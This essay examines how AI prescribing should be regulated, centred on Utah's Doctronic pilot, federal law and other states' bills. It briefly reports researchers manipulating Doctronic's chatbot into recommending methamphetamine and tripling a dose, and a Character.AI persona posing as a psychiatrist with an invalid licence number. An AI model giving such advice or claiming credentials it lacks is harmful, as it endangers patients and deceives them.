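The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the system was live. According to ABC News, the board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, said members were essentially told "no, you don't have a say in it."

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eight were physicians and three were physician assistants; neither of the two public members signed. The letter followed a report by security researchers who had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into recommending methamphetamine as a treatment and tripling a dose of pain medication. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that Utah's version has some separate safeguards.

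The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. Its officials pointed to the physicians who approved every renewal and said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They reminded board members that the board only advises the department and should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting. They also denied having any financial interest in the outcome.

The refusal did not address the board's larger concern, whether software should authorise renewals without a physician's decision, as it would in the later phases. The state had also chosen the medical reviewers itself, so their approval could not replace the board's.

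In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also compared Doctronic with telehealth companies, which have refilled prescriptions for years without patients' earlier records, and argued against holding Doctronic to a stricter standard. Supporters of prescribing psychologists similarly compare them with busy family doctors. Asking for consistency is fair, but the telehealth comparison doesn't show that the existing standard is good enough for a system that could handle far more patients.

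The board then corrected its procedure. On 21 May it unanimously ratified the letter, with both public members present, and voted for a joint meeting with the AI office (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The office's director, Zach Boyd, described changes made since the board had raised its concerns, so the letter seems to have had some effect, even though the state refused its main request.

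At the joint meeting on 18 June, James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, objected that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". The Utah Medical Board recorded that members asked whether they had the authority to propose a working group. A working group was formed, and the agenda for the meeting after July's included an update on its work.

According to the State of Utah's slides *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the group reviews what each AI system would be allowed to do and the evidence on its competence, oversight and monitoring, then makes recommendations to the medical board. The board only advises the department. Physicians now see proposals before the state signs them, a clear improvement, but they still can't stop one.

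### Money on both sides

Physicians have a financial interest in refills, which can bring patients back for paid visits. AI companies now also have a large financial interest. Legion has raised more than $23 million, including $17 million announced in December 2026, as Constantin reported. Its investors will expect it to grow well beyond one state's pilot.

Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk" and cite 125,000 American deaths a year from patients not taking their medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. People also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, and nobody has shown how many.

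Investors also influence the policy debate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many of the state bills to license AI medical services follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. Utah's advisory group on health AI includes a venture capital partner and a company chief executive, alongside clinicians and academics. Their experience is useful, but the state should publish its advisers' investments, just as it would want to know about the fees a physician earns for supervising prescribers.

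### Who could grant the authority

Utah gave the decision to its AI office, which can act quickly but can waive only state rules. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026), a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the approach a flawed playbook. Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

A medical board knows clinical practice and can investigate bad care, but its members may compete with the applicant, and few know how to test software. Physicians' control need not block a new profession. Louisiana's medical board, for example, has regulated prescribing psychologists since 2010, and Louisiana still has more of them than any other state. However, its legislature had already decided that psychologists could prescribe, and no legislature has yet decided that software can.

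The FDA has the most experience testing medical software. Federal law exempts some software from device rules, but only if it advises health professionals who can check the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on such software. For example, it said it would not enforce the rules against some programs that give a clinician a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. A program that renews prescriptions by itself does not advise a clinician, so neither the exemption nor the new guidance seems to cover it.

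Public Citizen quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that also concluded that Doctronic's chatbot "should probably be considered a device". The article warned that nothing would happen unless the FDA acted, and the FDA has signalled no plan to act. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the agency for permission.

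Another company, UpDoc, did go to the FDA. In late June it announced clearance for an AI product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by a clinician, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The clearance is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement, unless the FDA doesn't count UpDoc's product as a chatbot. Changing a dose is usually riskier than renewing a prescription, so it would be odd if UpDoc needed clearance and Doctronic did not.

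Congress could settle whether AI can prescribe under federal drug law by passing H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025. The act would count an AI system as a practitioner who can prescribe if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

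H.R. 238 would require more than Utah does, even though it sounds permissive. Under the bill, an AI could prescribe only if a state statute authorized it to and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. Utah's pilots have no such statute and no disclosed FDA review. The bill's two requirements resemble the rules for prescribing controlled substances, which also call for both state and federal authorization.

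| Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State AI office | Can run and stop pilots quickly | Cannot waive federal law, and relies on others for medical judgement |
| Medical board | Knows clinical practice and discipline | Members may compete with AI companies and lack software expertise |
| FDA | Can test software and control changes to it | Does not license clinicians or discipline them for poor care |
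| Congress, through H.R. 238 | Could settle the federal rules for every state | Leaves the actual testing to the FDA and the states |

The FDA and the states would do best to divide the work of regulating AI prescribers. The FDA could decide whether a particular version of a system is safe enough to use, while the state decides which patients and drugs the system may handle and investigates complaints. Neither should assume the other has checked everything.

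### Four models for the long term

The State of Utah asked its medical board to help evaluate four ways of regulating clinical AI after the pilots, and described each in only a line or two.

- Under collaborative practice, a physician would oversee the AI, much as physicians oversee nurse practitioners in some states.
- Under a licence, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules as it does for physicians.
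- Under a clinical trial framework, the system would have to prove itself in structured, monitored trials.
- Under lifecycle management, regulators would keep checking for bad outcomes, bias and declining performance for as long as the system was in use.

Collaborative practice is the easiest model to start, because the law already allows a version of it. It would also keep its existing weaknesses, including supervisors who read little of what they sign. One physician might supervise a system that handles thousands of patients, so the state would need to limit the number of patients per physician or require physicians to review a proper sample of the system's decisions.

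The licence sounds the most like a medical career, but the similarity is limited. A resident spends years learning from supervisors and carries that experience into later work. The results of an AI system's residency, like the pilots' agreement rates, would apply only to the version that completed it. The licence would therefore have to cover that version, and a company would have to hold it.

Trials would give the best evidence on whether patients do as well with an AI system as with clinicians, evidence the psychologist laws never produced. Trials can't show how the system will perform three years later. Lifecycle management could, but it offers no clear test for letting a system start. Utah could therefore use a trial to decide whether to authorise a system and continuous checks to decide whether it keeps that authority. The state would still need a licence or contract to establish who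 is responsible.

### A draft law for AI providers

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has drafted a bill for states to copy that goes much further than Utah has. The *Clinical AI Services Act* would create a new class of health provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The company would hold the licence and could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. Lithium and clozapine aren't controlled, so a state that adopted the bill could let an AI system start patients on either.

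A company would normally get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its system performed at least as well as human clinicians. It could apply to end the provisional period sooner. During that period, the state could limit the number of patients, the conditions treated or the area served, and require physicians to review a set number of cases.

The limits on patient numbers and area have a broad exception. With a physician's referral or attestation, they would not apply to consenting patients who live in a shortage area, have a severe or chronic condition, or can't see a clinician soon enough. Most Utah counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, so a cap on patient numbers might have little effect there. Prescribing psychologists were always too few to spread a mistake widely, and this exception would remove the nearest equivalent protection for software.

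The draft has stronger insurance rules than Utah's pilots. It suggests coverage of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, and requires a bond of at least $50,000. Coverage would have to continue for one year after patients' time to sue runs out, which would protect the last patients of a company that closed. The draft also bans advertising during care and requires companies to put patients' interests first.

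Its record-keeping requirements are weaker. Companies would have to keep a copy of each software version for only two years, although some patients in Utah have four years to sue. The duty would not cover inaccessible parts made by others, such as a general-purpose language model, even though one of those parts may have caused the mistake.

The limits on regulators are more worrying.

- A new rule that materially restricts AI providers would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board. Four members would be licensed clinicians and one a member of the public, so even if all five agreed, they would need another vote from the four members chosen for expertise in fields such as technology or administration.
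- The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy.
- Other licensing boards, including the medical board, could not restrict lawful use of a licensed AI service.
- If the state missed its deadline for deciding on a complete application, usually 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days once it swore that it met the minimum requirements.

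Few people would want a psychologist to gain prescribing authority because a board missed a deadline. Requiring substantial evidence before restricting a new system also misplaces the burden of proof, since rare harms take thousands of patients to detect. The FTC staff also asked for the least restrictive rule that would work, but they were writing about a profession with a long record.

Each state would also cap the damages for pain and suffering that companies in the provisional stage could owe. The cap would not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, and patients could still recover lost income and medical bills. The cap would leave patients bearing more of the risk while the system's safety is still unknown.

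ALEC lists the act as a draft. Its legislators must vote on the act and its board must approve it before it becomes official model policy, and ALEC has announced neither step. In 2026, Idaho (House Bill 945) and Iowa (HSB 766) considered similar bills based on the Cicero Institute's model. Both legislatures adjourned, and Manatt Health expected neither bill to advance this year. More proposals are likely because a national coalition is preparing bills for AI testing programmes in the 2027 sessions, according to Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

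### States moving the other way

Other states are restricting AI in mental health care. Colorado and Maine passed laws in 2026 that let therapists use AI only for administrative or supporting work and bar it from making treatment decisions on its own. These laws cover therapy and may not affect prescribing.

Vermont's law could reach further. It prohibits companies from offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of a study approved by an ethics or privacy board. The ban might cover a psychiatric renewal service that worked without clinicians, though the courts would have to decide whether a renewal counts as a mental health service. In the same year, Vermont agreed to let psychologists prescribe, so it was willing to extend that authority to another trained profession but not to leave a company's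 software in charge of care. The exception for studies would still allow a trial of the kind Utah is considering.

Some states are ruling out licences or titles for software. Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence. Oregon has prohibited AI systems from using nursing titles since January 2026.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, for practising medicine without a licence. According to Health Law Advisor, a state investigator searched the service for psychiatry and found "Emilie", a character presented as a doctor of psychiatry. The investigator described feeling sad, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. When asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it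 replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor."

Pennsylvania is asking for an order to stop what it considers unlicensed practice by Character Technologies' chatbot, and it doesn't have to prove that the chatbot hurt anyone. No court had ruled on the claim by the summer, when Manatt Health reviewed the case. Utah, by contrast, agreed not to enforce its own ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic. The two services are very different, since Doctronic tells patients they are dealing with AI and works under a contract with the state. But if Pennsylvania wins, other states will have a precedent for treating an AI company as an unlicensed practitioner, and a prescribing service that expanded beyond Utah without permission would be an obvious target.
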